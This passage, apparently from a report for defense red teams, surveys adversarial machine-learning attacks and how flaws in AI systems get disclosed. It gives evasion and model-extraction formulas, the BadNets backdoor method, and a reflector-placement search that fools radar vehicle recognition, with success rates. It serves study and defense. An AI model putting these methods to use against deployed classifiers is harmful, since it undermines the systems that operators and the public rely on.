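A defense team also can't tell from a warning whether this weakness deserves attention before the others on its list. If the team has only a few weeks for testing, I think it should start with the access each exercise required and ask whether its own adversary could get it. An army that recovers a crashed drone might reverse-engineer its software much as Skylight did with Cylance's. It would find it harder to repeat the Proofpoint attack on a program that sorts intelligence reports inside a closed network, because it would need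 some way to send in thousands of messages and read the scores.

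## Academic experiments behind the NIST categories

Most NIST categories come from experiments in which researchers attack a model they trained themselves on public data, whereas the researchers who fooled Cylance and Proofpoint attacked products that customers were using. Vassilev and colleagues count more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning posted to one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024, so their few hundred references can cover only a small part of the field.

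Evasion, backdoor poisoning, membership inference and model extraction each go back to a few experiments. NIST cites attacks by real offenders only for evasion.

### Evasion and the size of the change

NIST traces evasion to a 1988 paper by Michael Kearns and Ming Li. The choice is odd because Kearns and Li studied learning from maliciously corrupted examples, which is closer to poisoning. Work on evading spam filters followed in 2004. The modern category dates from 2013, when two groups independently used gradients to find deceptive inputs.

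Christian Szegedy and colleagues attacked image classifiers trained on either MNIST, a public set of handwritten digits, or ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They could read every parameter of the network and searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network choose a particular wrong label. For every image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. Battista Biggio and colleagues looked for handwritten digits and PDF files that a model would misclassify most confidently.

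Researchers now usually put a limit on the change. If f is the model, x the input and y the correct label, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε (epsilon) is the largest size allowed. The ℓ0 measure of size counts the altered pixels, ℓ2 is the square root of the summed squares of the changes, and ℓ∞ is the largest change to any one pixel. With ℓ∞ and an ε of 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, the attacker may change every pixel by up to 8 steps.

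A label flips abruptly, so gradients are no help in changing it directly. Attackers instead maximize the loss L, a smooth measure of how wrong the model's answer is. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

The gradient ∇L gives the effect of each pixel on the loss, and the fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the image back within a set distance of the original. An attacker who can't see inside the model can estimate gradients from its scores, or search for an adversarial image using only its predicted labels. Recent methods of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

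The limit ε stands in for a human observer. If the change is tiny, a person would still give the original label, so a model that gives a different one is clearly wrong. The limit makes the problem precise and lets researchers compare attacks, but real attackers have no reason to respect it. The Shanghai fraudsters replaced the camera's whole input, and the phishing attackers visibly distorted logos. A soldier who throws a net over a truck also makes a change far larger than any usual ε.

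Some academic attacks use physical objects. NIST's examples include printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and black-and-white stickers that mislead a road sign classifier. Object detectors are harder to fool than classifiers because they examine many overlapping boxes at different scales, and the attack has to work in all of them.

### Backdoors, membership inference and model extraction

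A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. Tianyu Gu and colleagues introduced the attack in 2017 with an experiment called BadNets, which used MNIST and photographs of American traffic signs. They added a small patch to some of the training images, gave those images a false label, and trained the model on the mixture.

The attacker in BadNets controls the model's training, as a contractor might if a customer outsourced it, and must also be able to put the trigger in the finished model's input. The resulting classifier labeled more than 90% of stop signs with the trigger as speed limit signs, while its accuracy on clean images hardly fell. It also misclassified a real stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it.

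NIST cites no backdoor attack by a real offender. The three real poisoning cases it cites are Tay, VirusTotal and an attempt to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and none involved a trigger. The US government was still worried enough about backdoors that NIST and a government research agency set up TrojAI, a program to detect them.

In membership inference, the attacker tries to learn whether a particular record was in a training set. The idea comes from genetics. In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed that summary data about a DNA mixture could reveal whether it included a given person's DNA, even if they contributed less than 0.1% of the total.

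Reza Shokri and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning in 2017, using data that included retail purchases and hospital stays. Their attacker can only query the target model but has similar data for training "shadow" models. Because the attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, they can train another model to infer from a model's output whether a record was in its training data. Against models trained on 10,000 purchase records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% on Google's service and 74% on Amazon's, compared with 50% for random guessing.

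A simpler version of the attack uses only a loss threshold. Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so the attacker guesses that a record was in the training set if the model's loss on it is below, say, the average for training examples. Against a military classifier, this might reveal whether an army had collected images of a certain vehicle. NIST cites no offender who has used membership inference, and the services in Shokri's experiment hosted models that the researchers had trained themselves.

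Florian Tramèr and colleagues introduced model extraction in 2016 by copying models hosted by Amazon and a company called BigML. They could send queries and read the probabilities that came back, and for simple models this is enough to calculate the parameters exactly. A logistic regression model computes a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x + b, and converts it into a probability p. The attacker can reverse the conversion:

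ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

Each query gives one linear equation. A model with d inputs has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 suitable queries determine all of them. Tramèr's group used fewer than 1,500 queries to copy an Amazon model trained on census records.

Larger networks are harder to copy. Matthew Jagielski and colleagues showed that finding even a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive in general, though attackers may still build a useful approximation. NIST again cites only academic research. ATLAS does include a relevant incident, in which Chinese companies trained models on Claude's answers, according to Anthropic.

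### The sources of NIST's real-world cases

Vassilev and colleagues have two short passages on attacks in the real world, one for evasion and one for poisoning. Together they describe ten cases, most of which also appear in ATLAS:

| Relation to ATLAS | Cases in the NIST document |
|---|---|
| NIST cites ATLAS as the source | Cylance; Proofpoint; two Palo Alto Networks detectors; VirusTotal |
| NIST cites another source, but ATLAS has the case too | The ID.me wig fraud; the phishing detector; Tay |
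| No ATLAS case study | The 80,000 attempts to fool ID.me; Gmail's spam filter |

NIST's account of the Cylance attack comes from ATLAS, so a team that finds the attack in both catalogs has only one account of it. Any mistake in the ATLAS record could be repeated in NIST's.

Differences between the catalogs can also mislead readers. Vassilev and colleagues describe a New Jersey man who used wigs and fake driver's licenses in a $2.5 million fraud, which they date to 2022. The wig fraud in ATLAS took place in 2020 and 2021 and brought in at least $3.4 million. Both entries almost certainly involve the same man, but a reader compiling a list of incidents could easily count two.

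For Tay and Gmail, NIST cites a paper by the security company Nisos. The paper surveys data poisoning and mentions the two attacks as examples, so it is a weaker source than an account from Microsoft or Google would be. The evidence for the Gmail case is especially thin. Vassilev and colleagues say that attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison the filter, but give no measure of whether the filter got worse.

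Other lists may not independently confirm the NIST categories either. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, sort attacks into eleven types and match them to entries in both catalogs. Evasion, poisoning, membership inference and model extraction appear in all three lists. However, the researchers say their analysis relied substantially on the works NIST cites, so the agreement partly reflects shared sources.

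### Radar and infrared in one line

NIST's taxonomy is "independent of the modality of the data", meaning that the same categories apply to images, text, sound or anything else. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) and infrared appear only in one line, which has no citation and lists them with lidar and hyperspectral cameras as other types of imaging.

Researchers who attack radar models use NIST's terms, including evasion and integrity violation, without difficulty, but the methods depend heavily on the sensor. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAIPAS* that physical attacks designed for ordinary cameras don't carry over to synthetic aperture radar (SAR), because the physics of sensing is different. For example, a printed sticker that fools a camera may be invisible to radar.

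NIST also had published attacks on SAR recognition to draw on. Lemeire and colleagues cite about fifteen, most of them from before NIST's March 2025 edition. A defense team could use the NIST document to choose a category but would have to look elsewhere for a method that works on its sensor.

### Corner reflectors around a vehicle

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into an image of the ground. It works at night and through smoke. People find the images hard to read, so users often rely on software to identify targets.

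Lemeire and colleagues, funded by the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, studied how an attacker could make software that recognizes vehicles in radar images mistake one vehicle for another. They used MSTAR, a public set of radar images that American military researchers collected in the 1990s. It covers ten kinds of vehicle, including the T-72 tank. Their main target was AConvNet, a neural network designed for synthetic aperture radar, which identified 99.6% of test images correctly.

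The attacker's tool is the corner reflector, three metal plates that meet at right angles and send radar pulses back toward their source. Even a small one shows up as a bright spot. The main experiment used four reflectors, each 30 centimeters along its edges, facing four directions so that one could be visible from any side. The attacker knows the model and the radar's specifications, but not the direction from which the radar will look. The search for a good arrangement has four steps:

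1. A program proposes positions and orientations for the reflectors, which takes 13 numbers.
2. A physical simulation calculates the echoes from many viewing angles and turns them into radar images.
3. The program adds these simulated images to the real images of the vehicle.
4. It measures the model's average loss, favors the arrangements that raise it most, and combines and varies them to produce the next proposals.

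In symbols, the program looks for the arrangement Θ that maximizes

(1/N) Σ L(f(O(S, aₙ) + O(R(Θ), aₙ)), y),

where the sum runs over N viewing angles aₙ. S is the original scene, R(Θ) is the set of reflectors, and O is the process that turns a scene into a radar image. This is the evasion problem again, but without ε. Since people struggle to read SAR images anyway, the change doesn't have to be subtle. The limits are physical ones, such as the number of reflectors and the area where they can stand.

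The results below give the share of correctly identified images that the model got wrong once the reflectors were added:

| Reflectors | Attacker's knowledge of the viewing angle | Images misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| 4, arranged at random | None | 7.4% |
| 3, optimized | None | 40.7% |
| 4, optimized | None | 69.1% |
| 8, optimized | None | 82.2% |
| 1, optimized | Within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| 1, optimized | Exact | 99.2% |

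The last figure is the least realistic, because the researchers tested each reflector on the same image they had used to place it. Earlier studies mostly assumed this kind of exact knowledge. An army might know when a satellite will pass overhead, but it would find an aircraft's path harder to predict.

Lemeire and colleagues conclude from the random trial that the attack exploits weaknesses in the model rather than merely adding bright spots. They are probably right, but the comparison is not entirely fair because the random reflectors also had random tilts. By the paper's formulas, a badly tilted reflector returns almost nothing to the radar. A trial with well-aimed reflectors in random positions would separate the two explanations.

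All of this was done in digital images, without placing real reflectors next to a tank. Lemeire and colleagues say that no one had yet published a physical demonstration of an adversarial attack on a SAR recognition model. Their simulation also leaves out echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors, and cases where the vehicle blocks a reflector from view. In practice, the best position for a reflector might cover one of the vehicle's optical sensors, and the crew would have to realign the reflectors if the vehicle shifted against its background.

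### Cold patches on pedestrians

The infrared study *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) included physical trials. Infrared cameras record heat, so the researchers used cold patches with smooth shapes instead of the detailed printed textures common in attacks on ordinary cameras. The attack uses a single pattern for every person, pose and scene, while most earlier infrared attacks required a new pattern for each. The attacker can design the pattern without knowing how the detector works internally.

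The researchers first tested the pattern digitally on nine pedestrian detectors and five infrared datasets. Their attacks with real patches then succeeded 92.59% of the time. Readers need the number of trials to judge that rate, since 25 successes in 27 attempts would give the same percentage.

This is much better evidence that an attack can work against a real sensor than the radar study provided. It is weaker evidence about military targets, because a pedestrian near a camera fills far more of the image than a vehicle seen from a high-flying drone, and a running engine gives off far more heat than a person. A red team that borrowed the method would also need to measure how long a patch stays cold.

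### Assumed access and public datasets

Experiments are the best evidence that a change to an input causes a model's mistake, because researchers can run the same image with and without the change. They can rarely make this comparison for real incidents such as the VirusTotal case.

Reports of successful attacks are also more reliable than reports of successful defenses, because a defense may fail against a more determined attacker. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that bypassed ten methods for detecting deceptive inputs and another that broke 13 published defenses. A defense team should therefore be wary of dropping an attack from its list because a paper reports a defense against it.

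The attacker's assumed access largely determines how well an attack works. Vassilev and colleagues call full knowledge of the model a very strong assumption, mainly useful for testing systems against the worst case. An enemy without a captured copy of the model would probably have to build a substitute and hope that an attack designed on it also works on the real model. In the radar study, reflectors arranged to fool AConvNet also fooled AlexNet 76.9% of the time, while MobileNetV2 was more resistant. But all these networks were trained on MSTAR, and a military model trained on secret images might have quite different weaknesses.

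The choice of data matters just as much. Labeled SAR images are scarce because they are expensive to collect and many operational datasets are confidential. Lemeire and colleagues chose MSTAR because the alternatives lacked repeated views of the same scene from many angles. However, all the MSTAR images of a given vehicle type show the same physical scene, so a network may learn to recognize that scene as well as the vehicle. The attack experiments also included images used to train the networks. A network trained on images of many T-72s in many landscapes might be harder or easier to fool, and experiments on MSTAR can't show which. A defense team with its own classifier and radar images could rerun the search on them, then put the reflectors in a field and fly a radar over it.

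## The channels through which flaws and attacks become public

A defense team that ran the reflector search on its own radar classifier might find a serious flaw. Other people would learn of it only through a disclosure channel, a route by which a flaw or an attack becomes known outside the organization concerned. The main channels have quite different rules:

| Channel | What triggers a report | Who decides | What the public can read |
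|---|---|---|---|
| CVE list | Someone finds a flaw in a product | Usually the supplier, or another body authorized to issue numbers | A numbered record of the flaw |
| Bug bounty | An outsider breaks a system that a company has opened to testing | The company | Often nothing |
| Coordinated disclosure | A researcher finds a flaw and warns the owner | The researcher, after giving the owner time | An advisory or blog post |
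| AI Incident Database | Someone submits a report of an AI failure | The database's editors | A public entry with descriptive tags |
| Conference paper | A researcher has a new result | The authors and peer reviewers | The method and the measurements |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Someone reports an attack or accident | MITRE | Nothing, as far as is known |

### CVE numbers and the argument over models

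Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the standard public list of software flaws. MITRE maintains it with backing from CISA. Each flaw gets a number and a short description, so suppliers and users can be sure they are discussing the same problem.

Suppliers have a large say in what goes on the CVE list. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is a trial scheme for leading AI companies that find flaws in other people's software. Under its rules, if the supplier has authority to issue CVE numbers, the AI company must leave the decision to the supplier. Otherwise, it must offer the supplier a choice of issuing body, and may publish a record itself after 72 hours if nobody else has.

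People in the field disagree about which machine-learning flaws deserve a number. The case against numbering flaws in models appears in NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. By NVIDIA's account, CVE policy requires a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA then asks whether the model failed at its intended function, and whether a number would help users fix this particular model. It argues that the answer to both is nearly always no:

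- **Model extraction:** the model answers queries as designed, and the fault lies with an application that allows too many queries or returns too much detail.
- **Membership inference:** leaking hints about training data is a general property of models, which the surrounding system has to limit.
- **Evasion:** the model applies its parameters as trained, and the application fails to catch the deceptive input.
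- **Malicious code in a model file:** the flaw belongs to the software that loads the file.
- **Backdoors:** these are the one possible exception, because the poisoned file is a specific object that users can identify and remove.

NVIDIA releases models itself, so it has an interest in keeping them off a list of defective products, but its reasoning works reasonably well for online services. The Proofpoint flaw, CVE-2019-20634, fits NVIDIA's rule because the email product exposed its scores to outsiders. The bias toward a video game in Cylance's antivirus software came from the model, but it was specific to that product and Cylance could patch it, so a CVE number would have made sense.

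The argument is weaker for cameras and radar. An application can limit queries from a suspicious account, but it can't stop someone from parking a painted truck in front of a drone. The designers could add a second sensor, but that is a much bigger change than a patch.

Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* starts from a similar premise, that poisoning and evasion fall outside CVE, but draws the opposite conclusion, that existing arrangements for sharing information need to change. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) adds that flaws in models are harder to report in practice. Every model makes some mistakes, so a flaw has to meet a threshold of statistical validity, and a single error such as one mislabeled truck is not enough to show one.

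The CVE program has leaned toward NVIDIA's position. In October 2025, a working group presented the CVE Board (2025) with a draft playbook on when flaws in AI products should receive CVE numbers. The group emphasized that most problems arise in applications of models, and it concentrated on issues such as prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files. No final version seems to be public. The program's forum in July 2026 was instead about the large number of ordinary software flaws that AI tools are finding. The notes from the CVE Program (2026) describe duplicate reports, false positives and overworked maintainers.

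Disputes over what counts as a flaw can be costly. MITRE reports that security scans omitted the missing login check in Ray, the framework whose users lost computing power to intruders, because people were still arguing over whether it was a flaw or a feature. MITRE cites an estimate of almost $1 billion for the hijacked machines and computing time.

### Company bounties and researchers' own disclosures

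A company that offers a bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws, under rules it writes itself. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 40% ran a bounty and another 16% accepted reports under a formal policy without paying. A further 36% had no public channel, not even an email address for security problems. Only 18% of the companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

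Whether a company will accept a report depends heavily on the kind of attack. Piao and colleagues counted how often policies explicitly included or excluded each one:

| Type of flaw | Policies that include it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

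Only five policies took a position on adversarial examples, the inputs used in evasion, and four of those accepted them. Tripadvisor was the first company in the sample to mention AI in its policy, in 2018, when it excluded its AI product. Companies that reject AI reports often argue that the model is behaving as expected, that the reporter has shown no real effect on security, or that nobody can fix the problem directly.

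Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle once a company accepts reports of AI flaws. Of the 33 bounties with public prices for AI flaws, 20 used the same prices as for other flaws. Nine paid more than for most comparable flaws, and four paid less.

A company can benefit from a bounty report without outsiders learning anything from it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organizations and incident databases. Nine allow public disclosure, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

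Researchers who want the public to know can instead use coordinated disclosure, in which they warn the owner privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish. The CERT Coordination Center can help when several suppliers share a flaw, and it publishes notices like the one on Cylance. The owner may not cooperate, though. Piao and colleagues describe an academic team that reported that invisible characters could disrupt several commercial language systems. The team received little response, and most of the companies left the problem unfixed at the time.

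Testing someone else's system also carries legal risk. Some companies reduce it with a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow their rules. Two-thirds of the policies that mention AI include one, compared with 18% of the others.

### The AI Incident Database and conference papers

Journalists, users and researchers submit reports to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Editors review each incident and add tags. Neither step requires the cooperation of the company involved. Submitters can stay anonymous, which only three of the 12 systems in Longpre and colleagues' comparison allow.

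Most of the database has little to do with adversarial machine learning. Piao and colleagues collected 1,130 incidents dated up to December 2024 and linked about 320 of them to companies in their study. Of those, 26% involved discrimination and toxic content, and 25% involved safety problems, failures and limitations. Less than a tenth were attacks such as model theft and adversarial examples. The owner of a stolen model has little reason to tell anyone, whereas people harmed by a biased hiring tool or an offensive chatbot can complain to a reporter.

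Academic conferences have nearly the reverse emphasis. In Piao and colleagues' sample of papers from four major security conferences between 2020 and 2024, model extraction and related attacks on private data made up about a quarter. Reviewers want a new method and convincing measurements, and they don't require a victim. A paper usually explains how an attack works in far more detail than a CVE record does, but it may concern a system that nobody uses.

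### MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative

Companies that have suffered an attack may be willing to tell other defenders but not the public. MITRE designed AI Incident Sharing for them. MITRE launched the initiative on October 2, 2024, after two years of collaborating on incident sharing within the ATLAS community (MITRE, 2024). More than 15 companies worked on the wider project, including Microsoft, Intel, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase and Booz Allen Hamilton.

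The scheme covers accidents as well as attacks, provided they involve a system that uses AI. It works in three steps:

1. Anyone can submit an incident through a public website.
2. MITRE considers the submitter's organization for membership in a trusted community.
3. Members receive protected, anonymized data about incidents in working systems.

The reports are meant to record which AI components and users an incident affected, what is known about the attacker, and how the victim detected the problem. MITRE based the format on STIX, a standard security teams already use to exchange threat information. The detection field is particularly valuable because the public ATLAS record of the Shanghai tax fraud contains little about how the fraud was detected.

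MITRE compares the scheme to CVE and to an aviation program it runs, in which participants share safety data to find hazards before they cause accidents. The aviation program is the closer comparison, because CVE publishes its records. The longest form that Longpre and colleagues compared was an ATLAS form, apparently the one for this scheme, with 53 fields, 15 of them required. It does not allow anonymous reporters, so submitters are anonymous to other members but not to MITRE.

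The public knows little about what has happened since. In *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025), MITRE promised to speed up sharing and distribute anonymized information about attacks and failures. A year later, Cunningham and Dotter listed what the project had delivered, including more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies. They did not report the number of incidents submitted, the number of members, or any findings from the shared data. MITRE does not appear to have published these elsewhere.

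Members of MITRE's incident-sharing scheme may be exchanging useful reports every week or hardly any at all. The scheme is designed to keep individual incidents secret, but MITRE could publish yearly totals by type of attack without exposing a victim. Until it does, a defense red team that isn't a member can't tell whether joining would be worth the effort.

### Proposals for wider reporting

Several researchers want something closer to the system for reporting flaws in ordinary software. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centers that would pass each report to everyone affected. Reports would carry tags, so Meta could subscribe to reports about one of its Llama models, and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity. The proposal also includes standard report templates, rules for testers, and legal protection for those who act in good faith.

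Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a tool for reporting AI flaws, drawing on a 2025 call for more open reporting of flaws in general-purpose AI. They found that someone who discovers a flaw in several companies' models often has to fill in a different form for each. In FLARE-AI, the reporter answers as few as six required questions and can send one standard report to many developers, security agencies and databases. The form accepts every kind of flaw, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The reporter chooses the recipients, and the system doesn't keep a central store of reports that an attacker could steal.

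This would remove much of the paperwork, but a company that receives a report can still do nothing with it. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, none of which was an armed service or weapons manufacturer. The omission is understandable because they designed the tool for models that the public can use and test, but it makes the tool a poor guide to what a military reporting system would need.

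The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Industries such as finance, water and healthcare already have such centers, which members use to exchange warnings about threats. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan gave the job to Homeland Security, the White House cyber director's office and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

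There is still no public sign that the proposed AI information-sharing center exists. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said the proposal was a "pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He also wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already do. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology industry's own sharing center (IT-ISAC), had raised a similar concern.

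A different group did start work in July 2026. According to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), it brings together AI developers and providers of essential services to share software flaws that AI systems have found. The Defense Department and the National Security Agency were among the bodies told to set it up. The group focuses on using AI to find flaws, whereas the AI-ISAC was supposed to cover threats to AI as well.

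CISA's position has also become less certain. Geller (2026) reported in November, in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, that the White House had left the agency out of public discussions of its new AI task force. An early launch of the AI-ISAC now looks less likely, because CISA belongs to the department that was supposed to lead it.

### What US military disclosure programs cover

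Anyone can report a vulnerability to the Pentagon through a disclosure program that its Cyber Crime Center (DC3) has run since 2016. In January 2021 the Pentagon expanded the program from public websites to all its publicly accessible information systems, according to DC3's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program*. These include databases, networks, internet-connected devices and industrial control systems. The program's director told The Record that the number of eligible items rose from 2,400 to about 24 million overnight (*How the Pentagon learned to love vulnerability disclosure*).

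By spring 2023 the program had processed 45,000 reports. A military network headquarters orders the owner of a flawed system to fix it. The public mostly sees summaries, such as DC3's *Bug Bytes February 2026* (2026), which breaks down a month's reports by severity and type of weakness. It also describes one critical report, in which researchers found old database files with personal information in public internet archives.

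Classified systems were still off-limits in 2023. The program almost certainly excludes the recognition model inside a drone too, since DC3's description of the program doesn't mention weapon systems and the model is hardly a publicly accessible information system.

Contractors have a separate, even narrower program. It is voluntary and covers only the public web assets that a company puts forward. DC3's *Defense Industrial Base Vulnerability Disclosure Program (DIB-VDP)* (2026) states that "No data is shared externally." Researchers submitted 231 vulnerabilities in 2025. The five most common types were familiar software problems, such as exposed information and web pages that let an attacker insert code. According to DC3's *DIB-Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, the initial one-year pilot enrolled 41 of the more than 300,000 companies in the defense industry.

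The best fit for a military AI model would be a bounty under Hack the Pentagon, which pays selected researchers to attack a particular system. The Department of Defense's *Hack the Pentagon For DoD Partners* (2022) explains that the system's owner sets the scope and chooses a public, private or classified event. Researchers undergo background screening and may come from the United States or other NATO countries. A bounty typically costs $250,000 to $800,000. An owner could in principle have a target recognition model tested this way, but would have to volunteer the model and find the money, and a classified event would add nothing to the public record.

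### One flaw in two systems

A commercial service that labels customers' photos might have an image model that mistakes a truck for a market stall when a checkered tarpaulin covers the hood.

A researcher buys an account and uploads several hundred pictures of trucks, with and without the tarpaulin, to show the error is consistent. She then looks for the company's disclosure policy. If the policy accepts reports of adversarial examples, the company may pay her and retrain the model. If it doesn't, the company may tell her the model is working as expected. Either way, she probably won't get a CVE number, at least if the company shares NVIDIA's view.

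She doesn't need the company's permission to publish the attack in a blog post or conference paper, or to submit it to ATLAS as an exercise against a commercial system. If a smuggler later used the tarpaulin to get past a border camera and a newspaper found out, someone could add the case to the AI Incident Database, also without the company's permission.

Suppose a military contractor has trained the same kind of model to find trucks in drone images. An outside researcher can't buy an account, so the people most likely to find the flaw are the contractor's testers, the military customer and the enemy. The testers would tell the contractor's managers and perhaps the customer. The contractor's disclosure program covers only its websites, and the Pentagon's covers systems the public can reach.

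If testers found that checkered tarpaulins could fool a military drone's software, a CVE record would reveal the weakness to the enemy, while the drone's few legitimate users could be warned privately. After an attack in the field, the contractor might consider MITRE's sharing scheme, if classification rules allowed it. But removing the company's name would do little good if only one drone fitted the description. The testers could perhaps demonstrate the effect on public images and write a paper that never mentions the drone. A journalist might notice checkered tarpaulins in footage from the front, but the footage wouldn't show how the drone's software had interpreted them.

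A flaw in part of the system could still become public. If the contractor used a common open-source library to load its model, and the library had a flaw that let an attacker run code, an outsider could find the flaw and request a CVE number without knowing that the drone existed.

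## Which attacks the public record misses

If an enemy used a checkered tarpaulin to hide a truck from a drone, the attack would not enter a catalog unless someone noticed that the drone had missed the truck, recognized that the tarpaulin was meant to mislead its model, and told outsiders. The catalog would also have to accept the case.

### Four steps from attack to entry

The chance that an attack enters the record is the product of four probabilities:

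P(recorded) = P(noticed) × P(recognized) × P(disclosed) × P(accepted)

Each probability covers only the attacks that passed the previous step, so the formula holds even if the steps influence one another.

Suppose that criminals attack companies' face checks 1,000 times, and that armies use camouflage against each other's image classifiers 1,000 times. All the numbers in this example are invented:

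| Step | Face checks: chance | Attacks left | Camouflage: chance | Attacks left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 0.5 | 500 | 0.05 | 50 |
| Recognized | 0.8 | 400 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Disclosed | 0.2 | 80 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Accepted | 0.5 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The catalog would contain 40 attacks on face checks and, on average, 0.25 camouflage attacks, so two equally common attacks would appear to differ in frequency by a factor of 160. The catalog would most likely contain no camouflage attacks, since the chance that all 1,000 go unrecorded is about 78%.

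Secrecy explains only part of this gap. The chance of noticing an attack differs by a factor of 10, the chance of recognizing it by a factor of 4, and the chance of disclosing it by a factor of 4. If armies disclosed attacks as readily as companies do, the gap would still be 40 to 1.

Exercises skip the first two steps because testers already know about their own attacks, as Skylight Cyber did with its attack on Cylance. If exercises and real attacks were equally likely to be disclosed and accepted, an exercise would be 2.5 times as likely as a real attack on a face check to enter the record, and 100 times as likely as a real attack using camouflage.

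Estimating the number of attacks from the record is much harder. If each of the four probabilities for face checks were half the value in the table, 40 entries would imply 16,000 attacks instead of 1,000. The formula also treats each attack separately, but one discovery can expose a whole campaign, which MITRE may then describe in a single case study.

### What practitioners report

Nobody seems to have measured all four probabilities, but there is some evidence about the first two. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Siva Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at 28 organizations, apparently the same 28 that Microsoft cited when it launched the Threat Matrix. They found practitioners lacked the tools to detect or respond to attacks on their models. According to Raff and colleagues, only six of the organizations were ready to assign staff to making their models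 more robust. Organizations like these probably miss many attacks, though we can't estimate how many from the interviews.

A more direct approach is to ask practitioners whether anyone has attacked their systems. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, put this question to 139 people who work with machine learning. About 17%, or 24 people, said that someone had circumvented their AI systems or workflows. The researchers then asked for a short description, and most of the descriptions were about something else or too vague to classify:

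| What the reply described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another ordinary security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Nothing specific enough to classify | 9 |

Even the five relevant replies do not all describe clear attacks. Two of the evasion replies concerned self-driving vehicles that misread images and planned dangerous routes, but the respondents doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose. One of the poisoning replies was vague. The other came from someone whose company had outsourced the labeling of its training data. The labelers felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work, which harmed the models.

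The labeling sabotage is probably the survey's most valuable finding. Someone recognized it as an attack, but the public knows of it only from an anonymous answer without a company, date or model. MITRE could hardly turn that into a case study, so ATLAS is missing at least one real poisoning attack. The survey reached only a tiny share of the people who might know of others.

Some respondents may also not have thought of an attack until the researchers described one. When later asked about membership inference, one respondent mentioned users who tried different comments to learn what triggered the company's spam and abuse filters, then shared the results, which resembles preparation for an evasion attack. Another said one very common family of malware had skewed a model, which looked like poisoning but was caused by a badly configured filter.

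Self-reports can also exaggerate threats. Grosse and colleagues included a made-up attack in their survey, in which altered training data would delete a model that had not yet been trained. Some respondents were highly concerned about it, although respondents overall rated it well below the real attacks. Only 29% of respondents said they knew about adversarial machine learning.

The 139 respondents also don't represent the industry, because the researchers recruited them through personal contacts and online communities. One person declined to take part because of confidentiality, and anyone working on secret systems would have had the same reason to decline. Eight people reported more than four circumventions each, but the survey was anonymous, so two respondents may have counted the same circumvention. The researchers conclude that attacks on machine learning happen but are less common than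 other security incidents. This is plausible, but respondents couldn't report attacks that nobody noticed.

The shortage of incidents may also be partly real. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners, mainly about who could reach their models and data. Outsiders could generally either query a model and see its answers or not reach it at all. All six kinds of attack in the study were possible in practice, but academic papers often assumed that attackers could alter more training data, or send more queries, than companies allowed. Fewer opportunities should mean fewer attacks by people who rely on the access a company gives them, though not by those who get access another way, such as an army that captures a drone.

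The same questionnaire asked people to estimate how likely they were to notice an attack. These estimates are little better than guesses, because someone who misses nine attacks out of ten has no way of knowing it.

A better method is to search for missed attacks directly. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of a model's predictions against careful human labels to set an upper limit on how common attacks could be. If reviewers found no attacks in 3,000 random predictions, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1%. This works only if reviewers can recognize an attack. They should do fairly well with phishing pages, but a reviewer looking at a drone image might miss the same camouflaged truck that the model missed.

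### Eight "real-world" cases

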